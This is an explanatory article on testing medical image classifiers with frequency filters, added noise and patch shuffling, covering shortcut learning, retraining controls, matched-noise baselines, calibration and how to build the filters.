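# Testing medical image classifiers with frequency filters, noise and patch shuffling

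## What the tests are and where they came from

In a perturbation test, a researcher takes images that a classifier handles well, damages them in one controlled way and measures how far its performance drops. The researcher may blur away fine detail, remove broad shading, add random speckle, or cut the picture into squares and shuffle them. Because the researcher knows what each kind of damage removes, the size of the drop suggests how much the classifier relied on it. Computer scientists developed most of these tests on photographs of everyday objects in the late 2010s. Medical imaging groups have since applied them to mammograms, chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and pictures of skin and tissue.

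Researchers use these tests to study robustness and shortcut learning. A classifier is robust if it keeps its performance under a change that should not alter the diagnosis. It has learned a shortcut if it gets the right answer from something in the image that is not a sign of the disease. The same drop in performance can indicate a lack of robustness, a shortcut, or neither, so interpreting it depends heavily on how the test is set up.

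### Classifiers and how AUC scores them

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each possible category. A medical classifier often covers a single question, such as whether a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) shows cancer, and returns a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely. Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN passes small grids of numbers over the image in many successive layers, and each layer works on the patterns picked out by the one before. Training sets the decision rule by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the scores fit the labels on a large set of examples. The finished weights are very hard for a person to interpret, so one way to study a classifier is to damage the input image and see how the output changes.

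To turn a score into a diagnosis, a clinic has to pick a threshold, say 0.5, and call everything above it positive. The usual measure of performance, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), doesn't require a threshold to be chosen. The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if a classifier gives three mammograms with cancer scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four without cancer scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve ways to pair a cancer with a healthy case. The cancer scores higher in ten of them. The exceptions are the cancers at 0.6 and 0.4 when paired with the healthy case at 0.7. The AUC is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

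AUC suits screening data, where disease is rare. In the screening population that Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues (2020) studied in *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening*, fewer than 0.5% of patients had cancer, so a program that always answered "no cancer" would be right more than 99.5% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a perturbation can change a classifier's decisions without changing its AUC. If blurring halved every score in the example above, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would miss all three cancers.

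### An image as a sum of waves

Two of the four common perturbations rest on a piece of mathematics from the nineteenth century. Any digital image is a sum of striped patterns, each a smooth wave of light and dark with its own spacing, direction, strength and position. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each pattern an image contains. For a grey image *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, with brightness *B*[*c*, *r*] at column *c* and row *r* (both counted from 0), and with *i* for the square root of −1, it is

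$$F[k,l] = \sum_{c,\,r} B[c,r]\,\bigl(\cos\theta - i\sin\theta\bigr), \qquad \theta = 2\pi\left(\frac{kc}{W} + \frac{lr}{H}\right)$$

Each pair (*k*, *l*) stands for one pattern, which repeats *k* times across the width and *l* times down the height. The formula multiplies the image by that pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products to get *F*[*k*, *l*], a complex number. Its magnitude measures how strongly the pattern appears in the image, and its angle gives the position of the bright stripes. The pattern for (0, 0) has no stripes, so *F*[0, 0] is proportional to the average brightness. An inverse transform adds all the patterns back together and recovers the original image exactly.

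Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats per unit of distance, measured in cycles per pixel or per millimetre. The finest pattern that pixels can hold alternates dark and light from one pixel to the next, which is half a cycle per pixel. Values of *k* beyond *W*/2 only repeat coarser patterns running the other way. Converting to cycles per millimetre requires the pixel size. The chest X-ray system in *Preoperative assessment of pleural adhesions in patients with lung cancer* produced images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, each 0.417 mm across, so the image spans about 43 cm and the finest pattern it can hold has 1.2 cycles per millimetre. A pattern that repeats four times across this image has stripes nearly 11 cm apart, on the scale of a lung.

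In a photograph of a cow in a field, the low frequencies carry the green of the ground, the pale band of sky and the cow as a dark blob. The high frequencies carry the outline of the horns, the hair and the blades of grass. In a chest X-ray, the low frequencies carry the dark lungs on either side of the bright heart and spine. The high frequencies carry the rib edges, the grain of the detector and the thin branching lines inside the lungs. The pleural study boosted the high frequencies to follow bronchi and blood vessels as the patient breathed.

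Images have much more power at low frequencies than at high ones. In natural photographs, the power at frequency *ω* falls roughly as 1/*ω*², so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Medical images follow a similar pattern. *A comprehensive survey of multi-modality medical image fusion* puts 80–95% of the signal energy in the low-frequency part, and *Automatic Radiographic Position Recognition from Image Frequency and Intensity* places the useful anatomical contours of X-rays in the lowest 2% of the frequency curve. However, energy is a poor measure of diagnostic value, since a detail as important as a hairline fracture adds almost nothing to the total.

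### Four ways to damage an image

The perturbations that recur throughout this literature differ in what they take away.

| Perturbation | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filtering | Fine detail: sharp edges, small specks, grain | Broad shading and overall layout |
| High-pass filtering | Broad shading and average brightness | Edges and fine texture, in their original places |
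| Adding noise | Nothing outright, but it buries faint contrast | Large, strong contrasts |
| Patch shuffling | The overall layout | The detail inside each square, and the histogram of brightness |

To filter an image, a program computes its Fourier transform, multiplies the result by a mask that is 1 at the frequencies to keep and 0 at the rest, and transforms back. A low-pass mask keeps a disc around zero frequency, which blurs the image. A high-pass mask keeps everything outside the disc, which leaves thin lines on flat grey.

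To add noise, the program draws a random number for every pixel, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and adds it to the pixel's brightness. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, point out that such noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. Most of an image's power is at low frequencies, so as the noise gets stronger, it overwhelms fine detail long before broad shading. Strong noise therefore resembles a low-pass filter, but it also adds random variation to the image.

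Patch shuffling, which needs no Fourier transform, cuts an image into equal squares and rearranges them at random. A chest X-ray cut into 64 squares still contains every stretch of rib and vessel, but the heart is no longer between the lungs. Shuffling also creates straight seams between unrelated squares, which ordinary images don't have.

### What the tests found on photographs

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked why CNNs recognised new photographs very well but could fail after changes too slight to mislead a person. Such changes should not matter if the networks had learned what a dog or a truck is. Jo and Bengio proposed that the networks had instead learned surface statistics, which are regularities of brightness and texture that training and test photographs happen to share.

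Their experiment used filters weak enough for a person still to recognise the object. One was a low-pass filter. The other was a random mask that deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%, drawn once and then applied to every image. They trained networks on one version of a photograph collection and tested them on all the versions. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, a 200-layer network made these errors:

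| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-pass test images | Random-mask test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random mask | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

In the low-pass column, a network trained only on normal photographs got 23.37% of the blurred ones wrong, compared with 7.07% for a network trained on blurred photographs. The blurred images therefore still held nearly all the information the task needs, and most of the first network's extra errors came from not having trained on images like them. The effect was smaller on photographs of house numbers, where the normally trained network's error rose from 1.88% to 8.31%. A 92-layer network did about as badly as the 200-layer one on both collections. Jo and Bengio took this as evidence that CNNs learn surface statistics instead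 of abstract concepts. The table supports the claim that the networks depended on the frequency content of their training images. It is weaker support for the absence of concepts, since the networks trained on filtered images did almost as well on normal photographs as the network trained on those.

Yin and colleagues later showed that classifiers can often identify images that people can't recognize. They trained and tested networks on severely filtered versions of ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories. The network was right more than 30% of the time on images with only the lowest frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour, and about half the time on images with only the highest, which were nearly invisible.

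Other work described the difference in terms of texture and shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which CNNs did much worse than people. But those images are so unlike photographs that their unfamiliarity alone could explain the result. They therefore built images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, using style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. People and networks sorted 1,280 of these into sixteen categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks favoured texture. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, chose the shape 22.1% of the time, and three other networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

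The preference for texture came more from the training images than from the network's design. When the group trained the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. That network was also more robust than the original to most kinds of distortion, but less robust to low-pass filtering. The texture claim shaped much of the later research, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) now dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, arguing that the conflict images themselves skewed the result.

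### Shortcut learning

The concept of a shortcut connects these findings to medicine. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left. The network learns the positions, so it does well on new pictures with the same arrangement but drops to guessing when the stars appear elsewhere. In medical imaging, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the available data without being a sign of the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists the usual sources: imaging protocols, marks left by a particular scanner, unbalanced patient groups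 and the routines of a particular hospital.

Detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays became the standard case. In 2020 many groups published networks that seemed to do it almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system the way those groups had. The positive images were 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health's Clinical Center. Every difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The team called this worst-case confounding. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), their computer science school at the University of Washington, that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

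On unseen images from the same two sources, the network had an AUC of 0.992, but on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain its AUC was 0.76. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half of the performance, which makes sense if performance is measured above the 0.5 expected from guessing, since that margin fell from 0.49 to 0.26. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set gave an even larger drop, from 0.995 to 0.70, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The gap remained when the team relabelled the images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some "positive" X-rays might show no sign of the disease.

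To see what the network used, the team computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image borders, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, the letters that tell left from right on an X-ray. The team then ran a small perturbation test on the markers, swapping them between one positive and one negative image and leaving the rest unchanged. The negative image went from a near-certain "no COVID-19" to roughly even odds, while the positive image kept its diagnosis with less confidence. To control for the size of the change, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Both marker swaps shifted the output far more than the random swaps normally did. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also pushed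 the output towards COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at a new hospital, the usual defence against shortcuts, is not enough. They found that networks can predict a patient's sex and the direction in which the beam passed through the body from an X-ray about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If men make up more of the COVID-19 cases in both places, a network that relies on sex will appear accurate in both. Differences in patient positioning also ran the same way in the American and Spanish collections. Part of the remaining 0.76 may therefore have come from shortcuts, and the team concluded that only a minority of the performance reflected real signs of the disease.

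The case also shows why no single perturbation can find every shortcut. A strong low-pass filter would blur away a marker, which is small and sharp-edged, but would preserve the broad layout that reflects patient positioning. Patch shuffling would break up that layout but could leave the marker readable in its new place. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) cites a shortcut outside X-rays. A skin-cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, associated surgeons' ink marks with melanoma, and its false positive rate rose by 40% in an external trial.

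### Why photographs are a doubtful guide

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues were the first to try all four perturbations on screening mammograms. They doubted that the results on photographs would carry over, partly because of scale. The cow fills much of its photograph, whereas the feature that determines a mammogram's classification can be tiny relative to the image. In the chest X-ray system described above, a nodule 4 mm across would cover about ten pixels of the image's 1,024-pixel width. Many networks built for photographs take images of 224 × 224 pixels, and shrinking the X-ray to that size would leave the nodule two pixels wide. Shrinking is itself a low-pass filter, so much of the fine detail is gone before a test on reduced images begins.

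Pixel values also differ. X-ray, CT and MRI images are normally grey and have many more brightness levels than a photograph, which has 256 per colour. The mammograms in the study by Oleszkiewicz and colleagues ran from 0 to 4,095. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 is easy to see in a photograph but hardly visible on that scale, so a noise level taken from a paper on photographs has to be converted. Skin and tissue images are closer to photographs in this respect, because they have colour and the colour matters.

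X-ray images are also processed between the detector and the file. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* notes that every mammogram is altered, and that what shows up depends on the machine, its settings and its software. Some of that software works on frequencies directly. *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography* describes a commercial program that processes an X-ray in several frequency bands and then adjusts the contrast region by region, to make air trapped outside the lung easier to see. *Quantitative evaluation of a deep learning‐based noise reduction algorithm in digital radiography* tested noise reduction on a chest phantom (a dummy that stands in for a patient) and found that its effect varied across the frequency spectrum. The "clean" images in a perturbation test have therefore already been filtered, often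 differently by each manufacturer, so the same cut-off can remove different information from two hospitals' images.

The most serious difference is in what counts as a good result. Jo and Bengio could treat sensitivity to filtering as a fault because their filters left the object recognisable, and anyone can see that a blurred truck is still a truck. In a mammogram, the fine detail may be the evidence of disease, as with microcalcifications, the specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues therefore argue that a mammogram classifier should be somewhat sensitive to low-pass filtering. If it scored a cancer just as high after the specks had vanished, it would have to be using something else in the image. Filtering also makes the label uncertain, because a cancer proved by biopsy may no longer be visible in the filtered image, and only a radiologist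 reading that image can tell whether it is.

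## Deciding what a test should answer and which controls it needs

If blurring the test images lowers a classifier's AUC from 0.90 to 0.70, the drop could be relevant to four questions, each of which needs its own experiment.

| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| What does this trained classifier use? | Perturb only the test images, and compare the result with random noise of the same size |
| What information do the images contain? | Train new classifiers on perturbed images and test them on images perturbed in the same way |
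| Will the classifier survive real image faults? | Compare its outputs on the same patients or samples with and without the fault, keeping the clinic's threshold fixed |
| Does it rely on a shortcut? | Change the suspected feature alone, and test on data where the feature no longer goes with the disease |

An image can contain information that a classifier ignores, so testing what the image contains does not show what the classifier uses. For example, even if a chest X-ray reveals a patient's race, a pneumonia classifier may not use that information. A classifier can also rely on a true sign of disease and still fail when a scanner's software changes.

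### Test-time perturbation and the retraining control

A test-time perturbation changes the test images but not the classifier. It removes information from the images and also makes them unlike any in the training set. This distribution shift can lower the AUC even if the images still contain everything needed for the diagnosis.

The retraining control takes the distribution shift away. The researcher filters the training images as well, trains a new classifier of the same design on them, and tests it on images filtered in the same way. Here is an invented example with two possible outcomes:

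| Classifier and test images | AUC, outcome A | AUC, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, clean images | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Original classifier, filtered images | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| New classifier trained on filtered images, filtered images | 0.88 | 0.72 |

In outcome A, training on filtered images raises the AUC to 0.88, so lost information accounts for about 0.02 of the drop and distribution shift for most of the other 0.18. In outcome B, training on filtered images hardly raises the AUC, so most of the drop reflects lost information. Jo and Bengio's results on blurred photographs matched outcome A. Makino and colleagues found both patterns in mammograms, depending on the kind of lesion.

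A high AUC after retraining proves that the images still contain the information, because the new classifier used it. A low AUC is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a different design or more training images might have given a higher AUC, or training may have gone badly. The new classifier should therefore be tuned as carefully as the original.

### The debate over remove-and-retrain

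Much of the argument about retraining comes from research on saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a classifier and which DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays. Researchers used to check such a map by deleting its top-ranked pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that accuracy might fall because images with deleted pixels look unlike those the network was trained on. Their alternative, remove-and-retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains new networks from scratch, five for each condition.

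In their most striking experiment, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Without the retraining control, the experiment would have suggested that the deleted pixels contained nearly all the information.

However, a retrained network is a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In one demonstration, they built an artificial dataset with sixteen features, only four of which carried the answer, and deleted the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, but with retraining it held until they began deleting the informative features. They counted the early fall as an error of the older method. But in their formula all sixteen features share a source of noise, so a fitted model can use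 the twelve to cancel noise in the other four. If the original model did so, the early fall correctly showed that it depended on the twelve, while the retrained result correctly showed that the data could support accurate predictions without them.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused the drop. Yet they also distrust test-time deletion, because training never shaped the model's response to such inputs, so that response depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights. They therefore propose training the model on both normal inputs and inputs with features randomly removed, so that the same model can be tested and used. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average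 of 0.7 percentage points. A hospital judging a finished product can't do this. A group building its own classifier can, but the extra training may change which features the classifier relies on.

#### Redundant features

The main limit of retraining is that the new classifier may use a different feature from the original. Suppose a tumour can be recognised by either its sharp edge or its brightness, and the original classifier learned only the edge. Blurring removes the edge, and the original classifier's AUC falls to 0.70. A new classifier trained on blurred images learns the brightness and reaches 0.88. This shows that blurred images still contain evidence of the tumour, but not that the original classifier could do without fine detail. Outcome A can therefore occur even when the original classifier relied heavily on what the filter removed.

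*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between what a model has learned and what the data contain. It proposes a control between no retraining and full retraining, in which the researcher freezes all the layers that extract features and retrains only the last one, which weighs the features to reach a decision. The network can't build new features, so any recovery must come from features it already computes. In the invented example, an AUC of 0.86 after this limited retraining would mean that the old features still work on blurred images and only need new weights. If the AUC stayed at 0.71 while full retraining gave 0.88, the fully retrained classifier probably found different features. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, the method runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.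 However, a recovered AUC doesn't prove that the original last layer gave those features any weight.

Other methods adapt one network to many perturbations. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) train a separate evaluation model that can predict from any subset of the input, though Hase and colleagues object that a separate model may not behave like the one in use. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the original model once, on inputs with random parts missing up to a set limit, and then test it only within that limit. The equivalent for filtering would be to fine-tune on a random mixture of cut-offs and test with no stronger filtering than the model was fine-tuned on.

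#### Learning from the damage itself

Retraining also lets a classifier learn from the perturbation. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks that recorded which pixels a saliency method had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images, because the shape of the masked region revealed the object's class. Masks drawn around lesions can cause the same problem. If only diseased images have a region deleted, the classifier can identify them by the hole alone, so healthy images need holes of similar size, shape and position. A fixed frequency filter doesn't add this kind of cue because it treats every image alike.

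Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by filling each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. Saliency methods then ranked nearly the same with and without retraining, so the researchers concluded that retraining could be skipped. This is good evidence for rankings, but not for the size of an AUC drop, which people testing medical classifiers usually have to interpret.

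The percentage of an image removed is a poor guide to how much information is lost. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each bird photograph and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that the remaining ones largely make up for scattered losses, which helps to explain how Hooker and colleagues' networks still worked with 90% of the pixels missing.

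### A noise baseline of the same size

A test-time drop also raises the question of whether the classifier is sensitive to this kind of change or to any change as large. The matched-noise baseline replaces the perturbation with random noise of equal overall size. Let *x* be the clean image, *x*′ the perturbed one and *N* the number of pixels. The size of the change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences:

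$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation *σ* contributes *σ*² to this sum at each pixel on average, so its expected squared norm is *Nσ*². Setting that equal to the squared norm of the perturbation gives

$$N\sigma^2 = \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma = \frac{\lVert x' - x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If a filter changes an image of 1000 × 1000 pixels by a norm of 50, noise with the same norm has a standard deviation of *σ* = 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that is 5% of the range. On the mammogram scale of 0 to 4,095, the same noise would have a standard deviation of about 205. In a colour image, *N* counts three values per pixel. With a million pixels, the norm of the noise varies by less than 0.1% between draws, but clipping values to the allowed range reduces the norm, so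 it helps to measure it again afterwards.

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues used this baseline on mammograms, matching the average norm across images. Matching the norm for each image is stricter, because a filter changes some images far more than others.

Matching the noise to the perturbation's size doesn't make the comparison neutral. A high-pass filter that removes the average brightness shifts every pixel by that average. If the average is 0.3, the matched noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.3, which would ruin most images, although subtracting a constant may do no harm. Restoring the average before computing the norm is fairer. Shuffling also requires strong matched noise. Swapping unrelated pixels gives a mean squared difference of about twice the image's variance, so the noise has about 1.4 times the image's standard deviation. A perturbation that does less harm than such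 noise may still be very harmful.

### Severity curves, repeated training and confidence intervals

Testing at a single filter strength can mislead, because two classifiers may both score 0.70 under a strong filter even though one lost its performance at the mildest setting and the other only at the strongest. Makino and colleagues used nine severities, measured in millimetres on the breast and starting from the unperturbed image. A curve of performance against severity shows where performance starts to fall, and therefore which frequencies matter. It can also reveal redundant information, since accuracy may hold until the last copy of that information disappears and then drop suddenly. The unperturbed image should go through the same software as the others, with every frequency kept, because an error in the transform or brightness scaling would otherwise look like sensitivity to the filter.

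Each point on a retraining curve needs several training runs, because a single run describes one classifier and not how the design behaves in general. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared fifty copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights and the course of their training. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on normal photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on normal photographs did little to predict how it would rank on pixelated ones. The study also tested ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that were identical except for the random start of their final training stage. Their AUC varied more on images from an unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set. Testing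 eight filter strengths with five runs each requires forty retrained classifiers.

The choice of patients adds a separate uncertainty, usually estimated with the bootstrap. This method draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the result. After hundreds of repeats, the middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. The bootstrap should draw patients rather than images, because several images of one person are not independent. Both the clean and the perturbed AUC should be computed on each resample, so that the interval is for the drop from one to the other.

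Rare diseases make these intervals wide. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.90 measured on 30 cancers and 1,000 healthy cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.97. A difference of 0.02 between the retrained and original classifiers would mean little on such a test set, and adding more healthy cases would hardly narrow the interval.

### Confidence, calibration and real image faults

AUC can miss a change in the scores themselves. Makino and colleagues separately measured how confident the predictions were and how far apart the scores of cancers and non-cancers lay. Calibration is another property of the scores. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 have the disease. In the eye-disease experiment, two classifiers had nearly identical calibration on four familiar cameras but differed markedly in calibration on the unfamiliar one.

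A threshold chosen on one scanner can work badly on another. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, fixed a breast cancer classifier's threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner and then applied it to others. The AUC held up, so the classifier could still separate the cases, but on one new scanner the threshold no longer balanced cancers caught against healthy cases cleared. Youden's index, which adds those two shares and subtracts 1, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect classifier gives 1, was 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after they stretched and shifted the scores to match the distribution from the original scanner, without using any diagnoses. Simulating a software update that sharpened the images also produced a sudden imbalance between the two shares.

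A perturbation test should report decisions at the threshold chosen on clean images, along with AUC and a calibration curve. If the test is meant to answer a question about real faults, the perturbation also has to resemble the fault. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues state that they did not choose their four perturbations for clinical realism. Makino and colleagues explain that a filter removes something known but may never occur in a clinic, while a change of hospital is realistic but alters many unknown things at once.

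Repeating the imaging avoids some of this difficulty. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends processing a subset of the same tissue slides on both the validated system and the updated one, then comparing the final diagnostic outputs. The patients and disease are the same, so differences come from the equipment and ordinary variation between repeats. Scanning some slides twice on the old system shows how large that variation is. For X-rays and CT, a second exposure means extra radiation, so reprocessing stored raw data or simulating the fault is often more practical.

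### Evidence for a shortcut

Sensitivity to a perturbation is not enough to show that a classifier uses a shortcut. The researcher also needs reason to think that the perturbed feature is not a sign of disease, and a test in which one changes without the other. DeGrave and colleagues met both needs for one pair of images by swapping laterality markers, with random patches as a control.

Retraining can show that a dataset contains a shortcut. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) trained and tested networks on data whose elements they had randomly rearranged. For X-rays and CT, they shuffled the pixels, which preserves only the brightness histogram. The networks still reached AUCs from 0.57 to 0.91 across X-rays, CT, heart recordings, lung sounds and clinical notes. On shuffled data from other sources, the average AUC fell to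 0.52, close to guessing. This drop matters most because brightness can be a true sign of disease, as when fluid whitens part of a lung, but a true sign should have carried over better to other sources.

Ong Ly and colleagues then predict performance elsewhere by taking the normal network's AUC and subtracting the amount by which the shuffled network's AUC exceeds 0.5. On one chest X-ray collection, the normal AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.63, which gives a prediction of about 0.72. The actual AUC on a second collection was 0.73. For heart recordings, however, the prediction was 0.52 and the actual AUC was 0.70. The subtraction assumes that the normal network relied on everything the shuffled one could learn, and retraining can't establish that it did.

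Other methods examine the network's internal values. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, includes probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover a patient's sex or another attribute from those values. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the attribute, but not that the attribute affects the diagnosis. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) test for that effect in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* with multitask learning, which trains one network on several tasks together. In some cases they found that a classifier treated patient groups unequally for reasons other than a shortcut.

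### What each pattern of results permits

The table assumes several training runs and confidence intervals narrow enough to separate the figures.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion | Conclusion that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUC falls at test time, with no other control | The classifier is sensitive to this perturbation at this strength | The images have lost diagnostic information |
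| AUC falls at test time but recovers after full retraining | The perturbed images still hold most of the information, and much of the drop is distribution shift | The original classifier did not use what the perturbation removed |
| AUC falls at test time and stays low after full retraining | This design can't recover the diagnosis from the perturbed images with the available data | Nobody could make the diagnosis from them |
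| AUC recovers when only the last layer is retrained | The original network still extracts useful features from the perturbed images | The original last layer relied on those features |
| AUC falls further than under matched noise | The kind of change matters as well as its size | The removed feature is a sign of disease, or a shortcut |
| AUC holds at every severity | The classifier can rank these cases without the removed information | It never uses that information, or its decisions are unaffected |
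| AUC holds, but scores or decisions at the fixed threshold shift | Ranking survives, and the threshold or calibration does not | The classifier is safe to use unchanged |
| Outputs agree on the same samples from old and new equipment | The classifier tolerates this change of equipment for samples like these | It will tolerate other equipment |
| New classifiers succeed on shuffled images from one source and fail on those from another | The first dataset offers a source-specific shortcut | The normally trained classifier uses it |
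| Changing a feature known not to be a sign of disease shifts the output more than random changes of equal size, and performance falls where its link with the disease is absent | The classifier relies on a shortcut | The shortcut explains the whole fall in performance |

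## Filtering out low or high frequencies

The controls described above rely on the filter removing the intended frequencies and changing nothing else. Whether it does depends on the shape of the mask, how brightness is handled after filtering, the units of the cut-off and any resizing of the image.

### Building the filter

Filtering an image takes five steps:

1. Convert the pixel values to decimal numbers and compute the Fourier transform.
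2. Move zero frequency from the corner of the array, where most software puts it, to the centre. A coefficient's distance from the centre then gives its frequency.
3. Multiply each coefficient by the value of the mask at that point.
4. Undo the shift and apply the inverse transform.
5. Bring the brightness back to the range that the classifier expects.

The mask has to be symmetric about the centre. Each striped pattern occupies two coefficients, at (*k*, *l*) and (−*k*, −*l*), which have the same magnitude and opposite angles. If a program deletes only one of the pair, the inverse transform returns complex numbers. Most programs then drop the imaginary part, and the pattern remains at half strength. *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial* (2026) describes a test that swaps neighbouring coefficients and keeps the symmetry by moving each coefficient with its partner.

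With *D* for the distance from the centre and *D*₀ for the cut-off, the two usual low-pass masks are

$$M_{\text{ideal}} = \begin{cases}1 & D \le D_0\\ 0 & D > D_0\end{cases} \qquad\qquad M_{\text{Gauss}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

The first is an ideal mask, which has a sharp cut-off. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used it on photographs in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. Its drawback is ringing. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of every frequency, and when the mask removes those above the cut-off, the rest no longer cancel on either side of the edge. This leaves faint ripples about one cut-off wavelength apart, the first of which overshoots by about 9% of the brightness difference across the edge. A classifier may respond to these ripples, which in a mammogram run alongside strong edges such as the skin line or a metal clip.

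Makino and colleagues used the Gaussian mask, which doesn't cause ringing. Applying it is equivalent to blurring the image with a bell-shaped spot whose standard deviation is 1/(2π*D*₀). For a cut-off of 0.5 cycles per millimetre, or a wavelength of 2 mm, this is 0.32 mm. The mask falls off gradually, leaving 60.7% of the amplitude at the cut-off. A pattern with a wavelength of 1 mm keeps 13.5% of its amplitude, and one of 0.67 mm keeps about 1%. An ideal mask with the same cut-off removes both patterns completely.

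This difference matters most in the retraining control, because a new classifier can learn to amplify any contrast the Gaussian mask leaves above the noise. An ideal mask is therefore better for showing that information is gone, and a Gaussian mask is better for testing a trained classifier without adding ripples to the images.

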